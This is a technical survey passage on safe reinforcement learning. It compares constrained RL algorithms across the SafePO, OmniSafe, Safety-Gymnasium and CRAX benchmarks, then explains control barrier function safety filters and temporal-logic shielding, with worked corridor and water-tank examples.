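Along with the tasks, the group published SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, each in its own file. Ji and colleagues used it for a study of 40 navigation environments, six single-agent velocity environments and eight multi-agent ones. They report return as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's return, and cost as a multiple of the limit, which was again 25.

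The velocity tasks were fairly easy. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98 per cent lower than PPO's, and its return was 45 per cent lower. In the published scores, every constrained single-agent method kept within the cost limit when averaged over the six tasks. Some exceeded it on individual tasks, the worst being a humanoid trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, whose cost was 2.38 times the limit. The methods' returns were also close together, so these tasks do little to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

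Navigation was much harder, which Ji and colleagues link to the random layouts. On the 20 navigation tasks the paper scores at the first level of clutter, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14, more than any other method, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met it on eight. No method met it when the racing car had to press buttons. The constrained agents earned little reward on button tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's best return with any of the five robots was 22 per cent of PPO's, and in that case it exceeded the limit.

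These scores also show that CPO is not generally the best algorithm on circle tasks, although Eckel and colleagues' results on their version of the task suggested that it was. CPO exceeded the limit on the circle task with four of the five robots, by 7 per cent with the ant but by a factor of three with Car. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit with three of the five.

Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian swung further above and below the limit than CPO during training, and that adding a PID controller reduced the time it spent far above the limit. They describe this as improved safety, but the final policies trained with the PID controller met the limit on only nine of the 20 navigation tasks, compared with 14 for plain PPO-Lagrangian. Tomilin and colleagues later found a smaller gap, also in favour of the plain method.

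With several agents, the familiar trade-off between reward and safety only partly returned. In the published table, the Lagrangian method stayed within the limit on all seven tasks, while the multi-agent version of CPO exceeded it on four. CPO's version got higher reward than the Lagrangian method only on the two tasks with a running "cheetah".

PPO is an unreliable baseline in some of these comparisons. It ignores cost, so a method that must also limit cost should not be able to beat a well-trained PPO agent. Yet on Point's pushing task RCPO, another Lagrangian method, earned 5.3 times PPO's return while staying within the cost limit, and on Car's pushing task TRPO-Lagrangian earned 1.38 times PPO's return. PPO had evidently not learned those tasks well, so earning a high percentage of its return on them may not mean much.

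### OmniSafe

OmniSafe, a library of algorithms from the same group, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024. SafePO keeps each algorithm in one file to make it easy to read, while OmniSafe splits the algorithms into shared parts so that a researcher can change one part and reuse the rest. Training PPO-Lagrangian on a Point task with OmniSafe takes about four lines of code.

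Ji and colleagues sort its algorithms into four families:

- on-policy methods, such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which learn only from the current policy's experience
- off-policy methods, which store past experience and reuse it
- model-based methods, which learn to predict how the environment will respond and train partly on those predictions
- offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data

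Unlike agents in the other families, an offline agent learns only from recordings, so it does no exploring and has no accidents of its own during training. Its policy may still fail when someone first runs it.

OmniSafe connects the algorithm to the environment through a component called an adapter, which collects data, puts it into the form the algorithm expects, and can also change the definition of the problem. Sauté RL, for instance, tells the agent at every step how much of its cost budget is left. This lets the agent become more careful as the budget runs low, and aims to keep it within the limit in every episode, not just on average. A researcher can turn an ordinary constrained problem into this one by swapping the adapter. Smaller components called wrappers do tasks such as rescaling actions. To speed up training, several processes run their own copies of the environment and the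 agent, and regularly combine what they have learned.

Ji and colleagues ran OmniSafe's algorithms in Safety Gym and on speed-limited MuJoCo tasks to confirm that the results were consistent with the original papers, and they supply the code to repeat the tests. Before OmniSafe, a researcher comparing a new method with five old ones might have had to get five separate code bases working. By May 2026 the library held more than 30 algorithms, according to SourcePulse's *omnisafe by PKU-Alignment*.

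### The successors' own maintenance

Activity around Safety-Gymnasium has slowed a great deal. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium* dates the latest release, version 1.2, to August 2023. By February 2025 the project had 70 commits (recorded code changes), and the newest was nine months old. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium* listed seven open issues and a latest update on 27 February.

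By about September 2025 there were ten, according to Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium*. The same page lists an average closing time of two months for all issues so far, but none for the nine opened in the past year, which suggests that nobody had closed any of those nine. The maintainers had accepted two of that year's five patches. The project has also depended heavily on one person, who wrote 37 of the first 65 commits. SafePO is even less active. As of May 2025, it had last been updated in March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Policy Optimization*.

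Some of the old installation problems are also returning. The README lists Python 3.8 or later as a requirement but excludes 3.11 because of a conflict with pygame, a graphics package. Versions 1.1 and 1.2, which updated the camera and GPU tasks, were too large for Python's standard package index, so the one-command installation provides an older set of environments and users have to download the current ones by hand.

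The group has meanwhile changed its focus, and PKU-Alignment now describes itself on GitHub as a team working on alignment techniques for large language models. It still displays OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium at the top of its page, next to its code for constrained training of language models. Ecosyste.ms records an update to that code in November 2025 and one to Safety-Gymnasium in early December.

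In July 2026, GitHub listed both OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium as public repositories and neither as archived. This is weak evidence that they are still maintained, because repositories tend to be marked as archived well after work on them stops. OpenAI had more or less stopped work on mujoco-py by the end of 2021, but Ecosyste.ms did not yet show it as archived in April 2025 and did so only by May 2026.

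Like Safety Gym a few years after its release, Safety-Gymnasium is now widely used, but its maintainers are busy with something else and it depends on ageing versions of other packages. Unlike Safety Gym, it doesn't rely on mujoco-py, a fragile package that only mujoco-py's maintainers could repair, so a volunteer could probably update it with modest effort. But more depends on Safety-Gymnasium, because at least one competitor now defers to it. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, the README of Bullet-Safety-Gym, a similar benchmark on a different physics engine, now marks that project as an archive and directs users who want something actively maintained to Safety-Gymnasium.

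### Other benchmarks

Several groups have built benchmarks for things that Safety Gym and its successor do not test well. The University of Toronto's safe-control-gym is for control engineers as well as RL researchers. Ji and colleagues describe how users can specify constraints and inject disturbances into a robot's inputs, state or inertia. This is useful for testing safety filters, whose guarantees depend on an accurate model of the robot.

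HASARD, by Tomilin and two co-authors, tests agents that learn from images in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter Doom. SafeOR-Gym's tasks come from operations research, the mathematical planning of things like production and supply, and involve no robots. Neither benchmark has three-dimensional physics, as Tomilin and colleagues note in a comparison of benchmarks, so they complement Safety-Gymnasium rather than replace it.

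CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology released in June 2026, could replace Safety-Gymnasium for many purposes. Most safe RL research still runs its simulations on CPUs, which can handle only a limited number of environments at once. CRAX runs the whole training loop on GPUs, using a version of MuJoCo written for them. Tomilin and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to 200 times. In their test on three shared tasks, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 parallel environments. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second with a humanoid and about a million on the other two tasks, which is 25 to 180 times as fast. Safety-Gymnasium is faster when there are only a few environments.

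Tomilin and colleagues ran their full set of experiments in two weeks on one GPU, and estimate that the same work would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. This speed let them repeat each run many times.

Four of the eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. The other four are new: a humanoid that has to crouch under a low ceiling, a walking robot that must not step into hazard zones, a "spider" that has to walk with certain legs off the ground, and an arm that reaches for targets across a dangerous surface. Some of the costs increase with the severity of the violation, so a foot that grazes the edge of a hazard incurs a lower cost than one that lands in the middle. Safety Gym's default assigns both the same cost.

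Each task has three levels of difficulty. For example, the spider must keep one more leg off the ground at each level. The table shows the number of tasks, out of eight, on which each method's final policy met the limit of 25. It also shows the number of settings, out of all 24, in which each method had the highest return of any safe policy.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest safe return |
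|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Sauté RL on PPO | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The row for the fixed penalty illustrates the usual objection to penalties. Subtracting cost from reward was enough on seven of the easiest tasks but only two at the hardest level. PPO-Lagrangian stayed safe as the tasks got harder because it adjusts its penalty, but both of its wins on return came at the first level. Sauté RL did badly for a method that aims to respect the limit in every episode, behaving much like plain PPO except on the arm and the hazard path.

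CRPO uses no multiplier and instead takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it isn't. In one episode of the easiest navigation task, a CRPO agent steered around most hazards and still reached 31 goals, while a PPO agent reached 33 by driving straight through them. On the hardest level, though, CRPO met the cost limit on only three tasks.

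FOCOPS, like CPO, looks for the best policy close to the current one, but it solves for the ideal policy first and then fits the network to it. It was within the limit in 20 of the 24 settings and had the highest safe return in six, arguably the best balance in the table. Tomilin and colleagues found it strongest on navigation and reaching and weakest on several of the tasks where a robot has to walk forward.

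They conclude that no method dominates, and the table supports this. The best method depends on how much a user minds exceeding the limit. Under Ray and colleagues' safety-first rule, PPO-Lagrangian would still have a strong claim to being the best.

Learning from camera images went much worse. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even PPO, which has no safety constraint. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward than with direct state measurements and had more trouble staying within the limit. CRAX's physics engine does not yet support every type of collision, and the study did not include multi-agent or model-based methods or any definition of safety other than the expected total cost.

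### Which old results still hold

OpenAI's code is still public, so in principle anyone can rerun the 2019 experiments by installing old versions of Python, TensorFlow and mujoco-py. The exact scores are unlikely to be reproduced in any newer benchmark, because the robots have changed and so have the PPO reference scores used to normalize raw returns.

The main 2019 finding, that Lagrangian methods keep costs within the limit better than CPO does, has held up reasonably well. To check SafePO, Ji and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's original training code on some of the same tasks. The table gives the final costs as multiples of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

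| Task | CPO, OpenAI's code | CPO, SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI's code | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| Point, button | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Car, goal | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Car, button | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The old result is clear with OpenAI's code, where CPO breaks the limit on all four tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on none. With SafePO the gap is narrower, and the order reverses on Point's goal task, where CPO has both the lower cost and the higher return (78 per cent of PPO's, against 47 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian). A researcher who tested only on that task, a popular choice, would reach opposite conclusions about the two algorithms depending on whose code they used. These scores may come from as few as three training runs, so some of the difference could be noise.

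Noise is less likely to explain the gap in results for the humanoid under a speed limit. CPO earned 5 per cent of PPO's return with OpenAI's code and 71 per cent with SafePO, and stayed within the limit both times. PPO-Lagrangian's share rose from 7 to 72 per cent. The algorithms are nominally the same, so the difference probably comes from settings and small programming choices. FOCOPS's results also varied between benchmarks. It was among the best methods on CRAX's navigation tasks but met the limit on only seven of the 20 in Safety-Gymnasium.

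The 2023 study partly qualifies the 2019 finding that no method could teach a legged robot to do its tasks safely. The robot, Doggo, stayed within the limit while earning 30 per cent of PPO's return on the goal task with CPO and 53 per cent on the pushing task with TRPO-Lagrangian. The second figure may overstate Doggo's success, because PPO may not have pushed the box very well itself. The 2019 finding still holds on the button task, where every method that met the limit earned at most 2 per cent of PPO's return.

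The number of versions is still growing. Besides CRAX, PyPI hosts a separate GPU version of Safety Gym, *mjx-safety-gym*, which needs Python 3.11 or later and so cannot share an installation with Safety-Gymnasium. CRAX has also changed some of the tasks it inherited. In its pushing task the box passes through hazards, and the goal moves at the higher levels. A score for "Point Goal, level 1" could now come from any of four benchmarks, and readers can compare it with another score only if both papers state the benchmark, its version and the training code.

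## Control barrier functions

The algorithms in these benchmarks learn about a hazard mostly by entering it and being penalized. When the designer already knows where the hazards are and how the machine moves, a control barrier function (CBF) turns that knowledge into a limit on the agent's next action, and a safety filter enforces the limit. The method comes from control engineering. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to cruise control and lane keeping.

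### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The designer chooses a function $h$ of the machine's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It works as a margin of safety. For a robot in a corridor with a wall at position 10, $h$ can simply be the distance left, $10-x$. The barrier condition on an action $u$ is

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer picks. Far from the boundary the margin may shrink quickly, close to it only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. (In the general version, any continuous increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h=0$ can replace $\alpha h$.)

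To see why this keeps the system inside, suppose the margin always shrinks at the fastest permitted rate. Then $\dot h=-\alpha h$, whose solution is exponential decay, and exponential decay approaches zero without reaching it. Any other permitted behaviour shrinks the margin no faster, so

$$h(x(t))\ \ge\ h(x(0))\,e^{-\alpha t}\ >\ 0 .$$

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in a set exactly when $h$ is not falling at the boundary. A controller that followed only this rule could drive at full speed up to the wall and would then have to stop instantly. Engineers in the 2000s often used a much stricter rule, that $h$ may never fall anywhere, which in the corridor forbids every step towards the wall. The newer condition avoids both problems. It is also no stricter than necessary, because if any controller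 can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, $h$ meets the condition for some choice of the increasing function.

The condition is also useful outside the set. If something pushes the robot to position 10.5, $h$ is −0.5, and with $\alpha=1$ the margin must grow by at least 0.5 per second, so the robot has to back away from the wall.

### The optimisation problem at each step

Most of this work assumes that the machine moves according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ is how the state drifts without any control and $g$ is how the action pushes it. The barrier condition is then linear in the action, and the filter solves

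$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x).$$

Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough to repeat at every time step. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, the solution is a short formula. The filter keeps the proposed action if it meets the condition, and otherwise shifts it in the direction that raises $\dot h$ fastest, just far enough to comply.

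Suppose the robot's action in the corridor is its speed. Then $\dot h=-u$, and the condition becomes $u\le\alpha(10-x)$. With $\alpha=1$ and the robot at position 8, the limit is 2. The filter cuts a proposed speed of 5 to 2 and leaves a proposed speed of 1 unchanged. If the policy keeps proposing 5, the distance to the wall falls from 2 to 0.74 after one second, 0.27 after two and 0.10 after three. On an open floor, if the policy proposes a speed of 5 towards the wall and 3 along it, the filter cuts the first to 2 and leaves the second at 3, because it removes only the dangerous part of the motion.

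A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot slow down later. With $\alpha=5$, the limit at position 8 is 10, so the filter would not reduce a speed of 5 until the robot passed position 9. Setting $\alpha$ very high is dangerous because a real controller acts at intervals. If it updates ten times a second and $\alpha$ is 20, the permitted speed at position 8 is 40, and the robot can travel 4 units before the next update, which takes it through the wall. To prevent this, $\alpha$ times the interval between updates has to stay below 1.

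The same program can also handle a task while giving safety priority. For cruise control, $h$ is the distance to the car in front minus a minimum time gap multiplied by the driver's own speed. Ames and colleagues let the program deviate from the driver's chosen speed, with a penalty, but require it to keep the safe distance. When a slower car appears ahead, the controller drops below the chosen speed to keep that distance.

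### Joining the filter to reinforcement learning

The simplest approach is to train a policy as usual and add the filter at deployment. This doesn't make training safer, and the policy has never experienced the filter's corrections. The filter can also run during training to protect the learner. Another option is to leave the actions unchanged and reduce the reward when a proposed action violates the barrier condition.

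*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) finds that reward shaping is easy to add but has the usual weaknesses of a penalty. Filters enforce the condition whenever a permitted action exists, but they can severely restrict exploration.

Filtering during training can also keep the policy from learning to avoid unsafe actions. If the policy proposes a speed of 5, the filter changes it to 2, and the episode goes well, the reward gives the policy no reason to stop proposing 5.

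### CBF-RL

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues at Caltech (2025) set out to train a humanoid robot to behave safely after they removed its safety filter. A filter needs accurate estimates of the robot's position and surroundings, but on a real humanoid these estimates are noisy and onboard computing power is limited. They therefore ran the filter only in simulation and combined it with a safety reward.

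At each training step the policy proposes a velocity, the filter calculates the nearest permitted one, and the simulated robot carries that one out. The policy then receives two penalties. One is the amount by which its proposal breaks the barrier condition. The other rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap between the proposed and filtered velocities grows. In the corridor, a proposed speed of 5 against a limit of 2 breaks the condition by 3 and differs from the filtered speed by 3, so the two penalties total about 4 before weighting. A proposal of 2 or less incurs no penalty.

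The barrier condition applies to continuous motion, but simulators advance in discrete time steps. For a robot that controls its own velocity, Yang and colleagues proved that after $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$ the margin is at least $(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k$ times its starting value, minus an error. The error comes from the curvature of $h$, so it is zero for a flat wall, and it approaches zero as the steps get shorter. Their humanoid simulation used steps of 0.005 seconds.

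They first tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. They trained four policies and measured how often each reached its goal in 1,000 new layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
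| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without protection, apparently because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Adding the safety reward largely fixed this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

With the filter off, the combined method beat the safety reward alone by only 0.8 points over 1,000 layouts, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Without a filter, the combined policy then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts and the reward-only policy in 87.6 per cent. The stronger argument for filtering during training is that both policies trained with the filter learned faster and avoided violations while learning.

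The group trained a policy to control the 12 lower-body joints of the Unitree G1 humanoid. For obstacle avoidance, they modeled the robot as a disc whose velocity can be set directly, and defined $h$ as the distance from the disc to the nearest obstacle. For stairs, $h$ was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the vertical face of the next step.

The policies then ran on the real robot with no further training and no filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator's commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs made of wooden pallets and several outdoor concrete flights by sensing its joint positions, without vision. On stairs with 30-centimetre risers, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms, but went up and down with the CBF-RL policy.

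These are demonstrations, with no counts of successes and failures. The stair policy's reward also had a foot-clearance term adapted to the stairs and a penalty on the swinging foot's contact force, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference. Without the filter, the robot no longer has the mathematical guarantee and relies on behavior it learned in simulation.

### Training a policy for the filter it will keep

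If the filter will stay in place after training, the policy may as well learn to use it. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a policy on the task reward alone, with no penalty for relying on the filter, which becomes part of the policy's environment. Oh and colleagues have proved that, with a perfect filter, this approach loses no reward compared with the best safe policy.

A policy can perform much better when it adapts to the filter. On the circle task for the Car robot, FAITH had no unsafe episodes and an average return of 19.2. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the policy from adapting to the filter, the average return fell to 9.0 and the share of safe episodes fell to 98.4 per cent. The filter in these experiments is a neural network.

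Computation has been the obstacle to this kind of training with an exact barrier filter. To improve the policy by gradient descent, the algorithm has to work out how a small change in the proposed action would change the filtered one, at every step of every simulated run. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had typically limited earlier work to machines whose state can be described by at most 16 numbers.

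The method splits the quadratic program into two easy projections and alternates between them until the answer converges. It then differentiates only the last round, which approximates the exact gradient and takes less compute. It handled problems with 1,200 state variables and 400 controls, and its demonstrations include 100 simulated quadcopters flying together. Because it uses the equations of motion throughout, it is closer to classical optimal control than to learning by trial and error.

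A filter can also be improved by redefining which safe action counts as "closest" to the original. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, point out that the smallest change to an action can harm the task more than a larger one. For example, turning might set a drone back much more than slowing down, even if the turn is the smaller correction. They therefore weight each direction of change by how sharply long-term reward falls in that direction.

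The safety proof still holds because it depends only on which actions are permitted, not on how the filter chooses among them. In a quadrotor simulation, the weighted filter kept the drone safe and lost less value than the ordinary one. However, the weights must come from an estimate of long-term reward, so a bad estimate would reduce performance.

### Someone has to supply the barrier and the model

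Nobody can write down the full safe set of a humanoid with 29 joints, so engineers usually simplify the machine, as Yang and colleagues did when they treated the G1 as a moving disc. They write the barrier for the simple model and rely on an existing walking controller to follow the filtered velocity, so the guarantee strictly applies to the model rather than the robot.

Such a barrier can still work well. Zhang and colleagues tested one on a simulated G1 that had to follow walking commands while keeping every part of its body out of a protected area. Without a filter, 80.4 per cent of episodes were safe. The simple barrier raised this to 99.7 per cent with $\alpha=1$, but only to 94.8 per cent with $\alpha=5$. FAITH, which uses a filter learned for the whole body, reached 99.95 per cent with almost the same return as the $\alpha=1$ barrier. Over 4,096 episodes, that is about 2 unsafe episodes,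 compared with 12 for the $\alpha=1$ barrier.

Specifying $h$ is therefore fairly easy when the danger is a place to avoid, but much harder when nobody knows how to measure the danger from the machine's state.

Errors in the model are a separate problem, which the theory handles fairly well. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set.

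Suppose the robot in the corridor may move up to 0.5 faster than its controller intends. The margin $h$ can then fall until $\alpha h=-0.5$, so with $\alpha=1$ the robot could end up 0.5 past the line. To allow for this, the designer can draw the line 0.5 before the real wall. A higher $\alpha$ would reduce the overshoot but make the robot brake later, which is a problem if the controller updates slowly or the brakes are weak.

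Researchers can know the size of the enlargement only if they know the size of the error. When they don't, they often estimate the disturbance while the machine runs, using statistical models or a disturbance observer, which infers the disturbance from the gap between expected and actual motion. Kushwaha and Biron note that errors in this estimate also weaken the guarantee.

### When no action is permitted

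In the corridor example, the robot could reach any speed instantly. Real machines have to accelerate, and their motors and brakes have limits. If the action is an acceleration, it doesn't appear in $\dot h$, so the condition above can't restrict it.

Ames and colleagues' 2019 overview deals with this by using the second derivative as well. For the corridor, one such rule is

$$a\ \le\ (10-x)-2v ,$$

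where $a$ is the acceleration and $v$ the speed. At position 8 and a speed of 1.8, it requires an acceleration of −1.6 or lower. If the brakes can only manage −1, no available action satisfies the rule and the quadratic program has no solution. Yet the robot isn't doomed, since braking at full strength would stop it in 1.62 units and it has 2. The fault lies in a barrier that takes no account of the brakes.

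In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a simulated vehicle with limited acceleration had to stay within a strip while its reward favoured moving outwards. They trained policies through a barrier that treated speed as freely adjustable, and tested them from starting states from which the vehicle could stay safe. With $\alpha=0.5$, 99.95 per cent of episodes were safe, with some loss of reward, but no episodes were safe with $\alpha=3$. A barrier calculated from the true braking limit kept every episode safe and achieved almost exactly the best possible return.

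So the best reply is to build the limits into $h$. The 2019 overview does this with a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking: the value of $h$ is the smallest margin the machine would ever have if it began the manoeuvre now. For the corridor with a braking limit of 1 this gives

$$h=10-x-\tfrac12 v^2 ,$$

which is 0.38 in the case above. Whenever $h$ is positive or zero, the backup manoeuvre itself meets the barrier condition, so there is always a permitted action. Simple machines have formulas like this one. For others, the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre and also calculate how the result would change from nearby states, which gets expensive as the number of state variables grows.

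*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) offers another remedy for machines with linear dynamics. Its tests show in advance that the program will have a solution throughout a region, and detect conflicts that no choice of rate could remove.

A common but cruder fix is to add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the barrier condition but penalizes the violation. The program then always has a solution, but safety again depends on a penalty whose size is hard to choose. Kushwaha and Biron add that slack can conceal errors in the model.

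When safety is impossible, as it can be after a hard shove, a filter should keep harm as low as possible. In FAITH, the filter moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. Zhang and colleagues pushed the simulated humanoid near a protected area representing a person, and it learned to give up its balance and fall away from the area.

It stayed clear in 85.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 21.5 per cent with no filter and 84.5 per cent with the best of the simple barriers. The one-point lead over that barrier is too small to mean much. In the episodes where every method failed, it intruded slightly less on average, though the results varied widely. The real robot also fell away from a stack of boxes under a strong push, but the group reports no statistics for the hardware.

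### Robots that stop behind obstacles

A filter can keep a robot safe while preventing it from reaching its goal. Suppose a round pillar stands directly between the robot and the goal, and the policy's proposed motion is always straight toward the goal. The filter removes more of this forward motion as the robot nears the pillar, and removes all of it at the surface, where $h$ is zero. The proposed motion has no sideways component to take the robot around the pillar, so the robot stays there indefinitely.

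*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses what happens when a safety filter is added to a controller that would otherwise reach its goal from any starting point. The filter can create unwanted resting points like this one, endless loops, or paths that run off without limit.

A resting point matters less if a small nudge frees the robot. With the policy just described, a nudge to one side lets the robot slide round the pillar, so the resting point is unstable and ordinary noise will free the robot. But a controller that corrects sideways errors much more strongly than forward ones can pull the robot back to the line behind the pillar and hold it there. The resting point then traps robots from a whole region of starting positions.

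Since the traps depend on the controller, a designer can remove them through training. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) jointly adjust the controller, the rate $\alpha$ and the weights that define the closest action. Each round of training simulates the filtered robot from many starting points and rewards parameters that bring it near the goal.

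In the hardest test, with five elliptical obstacles inside a box, the original controller had three traps. After training, only unstable resting points remained, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled starting point.

Chen and colleagues work with linear systems and linear controllers, and their experiments use robots that move in two dimensions and control their own velocity. At least one unstable resting point always remains around a single obstacle, regardless of training, but this seems a minor drawback.

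An ordinary RL policy trained with the filter on may avoid many traps anyway, since it loses reward by standing still. The CBF-RL navigation test penalised running out of time, and both policies trained with the filter reached the goal in about 99 per cent of layouts when the filter was on, so they can rarely have got stuck.

### Barriers learned by neural networks

When researchers can't write a suitable $h$, they can train a neural network to approximate one, or to estimate directly whether an action is safe. The safety proof requires a permitted action at every state in the safe set, but training checks only the states it samples. A network that is right about nearly all states can still be wrong at part of the boundary, and an agent searching for reward may find that error.

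FAITH's network predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the machine behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Zhang and colleagues state that the prediction is a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. Its accuracy depends on details of training.

On the vehicle-in-a-strip task, the full method was safe in every episode. Without practice runs by a separate safety-seeking policy, the share of safe episodes fell to 84 per cent on average and varied greatly between training runs. Halving the maximum penalty for unsafe actions had little effect, but cutting it to a quarter left almost no safe episodes.

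A learned barrier is best verified after training. Kushwaha and Biron describe methods in which a learner trains the policy with barrier terms in its objective, and a verifier then solves an optimisation problem to check each barrier. This gives stronger assurance but requires extra computation, and it works only on systems the verifier can handle.

An older alternative is to restrict $h$ to polynomials. If the equations of motion are also polynomials, a solver can try to rewrite the safety conditions as sums of squares, which can never be negative, and so prove them for every state. Researchers have found barriers for lane keeping and cruise control this way. The solver may find a smaller safe set than necessary, and the approach needs the equations of motion, which designers of complicated robots often lack.

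## Shielding

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events. A valve may have to stay open for three seconds once it opens, or a robot may have to leave a hot surface within two steps. Whether an action is safe then depends partly on what happened earlier, so a margin based only on the machine's current position and speed is not enough. A shield is a safety filter for such rules. Software computes it before training from a rule written in formal logic and a finite model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to RL from earlier work on ordinary control software.

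### From a rule to a game

Designers write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". For example,

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}\big)$$

means that whenever a valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the step after that. A shield can enforce only rules that an agent breaks at some definite moment, such as "the tank never overflows". "The tank eventually fills" is not one of these, because however long the tank has stayed half empty, it might still fill later.

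The designers also need an abstraction, a finite model of what may happen after each action. It can omit anything irrelevant to the rule and needs no probabilities, but it must include every relevant outcome the real environment could produce.

The rule and the abstraction define a game. In each round, the agent picks an action and an imagined opponent picks one of the outcomes that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the rule is ever violated. To solve the game, an algorithm discards any state in which every available action could lead to a violation or to a discarded state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states are called winning states because the agent can obey the rule forever from them, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are winning states.

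Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

### A water tank by hand

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank with an inlet valve. A six-litre version is small enough to solve by hand. At each step, the water level stays the same or falls by 1 litre if the valve is closed, and stays the same or rises by 1 or 2 litres if it is open. The level must stay between 1 and 6 litres, and after any change the valve must keep its new setting for at least two steps.

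A state therefore consists of the level, the valve's setting and whether the valve is free to change or locked because it has just changed. That gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. Three of them are lost:

- closed and locked at 1 litre, because the last litre may drain away
- open and locked at 5 litres, because the level may rise to 7
- open and locked at 6 litres, because the level may rise to 8

A second pass finds no more lost states, so the other 21 are winning. The rule allows only one action when the valve is locked. When the valve is free, the shield works as follows.

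| Valve now | Level in litres | Actions permitted | Action removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | open | stay closed |
| Closed | 2 | open, stay closed | none |
| Closed | 3 to 6 | stay closed | open |
| Open | 1 or 2 | stay open | close |
| Open | 3 or 4 | stay open, close | none |
| Open | 5 or 6 | close | stay open |

The shield blocks opening the valve at 3 litres because water could spill two steps later. The level can reach only 5 litres after the first step, but the valve must then stay open for one more step, which could bring the level to 7.

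The same arithmetic explains the shield for the full-sized tank, where the valve must keep each setting for three seconds and the level must stay below 100 litres. Three seconds of filling at 2 litres per second raises the level from 93 litres to 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Three seconds of draining lowers the level from 4 litres to 1, so the valve must stay open until the level reaches 4. This game has 602 states, and a computer built the shield in less than a second.

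### A menu of actions or a correction

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The agent learns as if no other actions existed, and every reward it receives follows from an action it chose. The training algorithm must handle a list that changes from step to step. The agent also needs to observe the shield's state. In the small tank, an agent that observes 2 litres and a closed valve can't determine whether it can open the valve unless it also observes whether the valve is locked.

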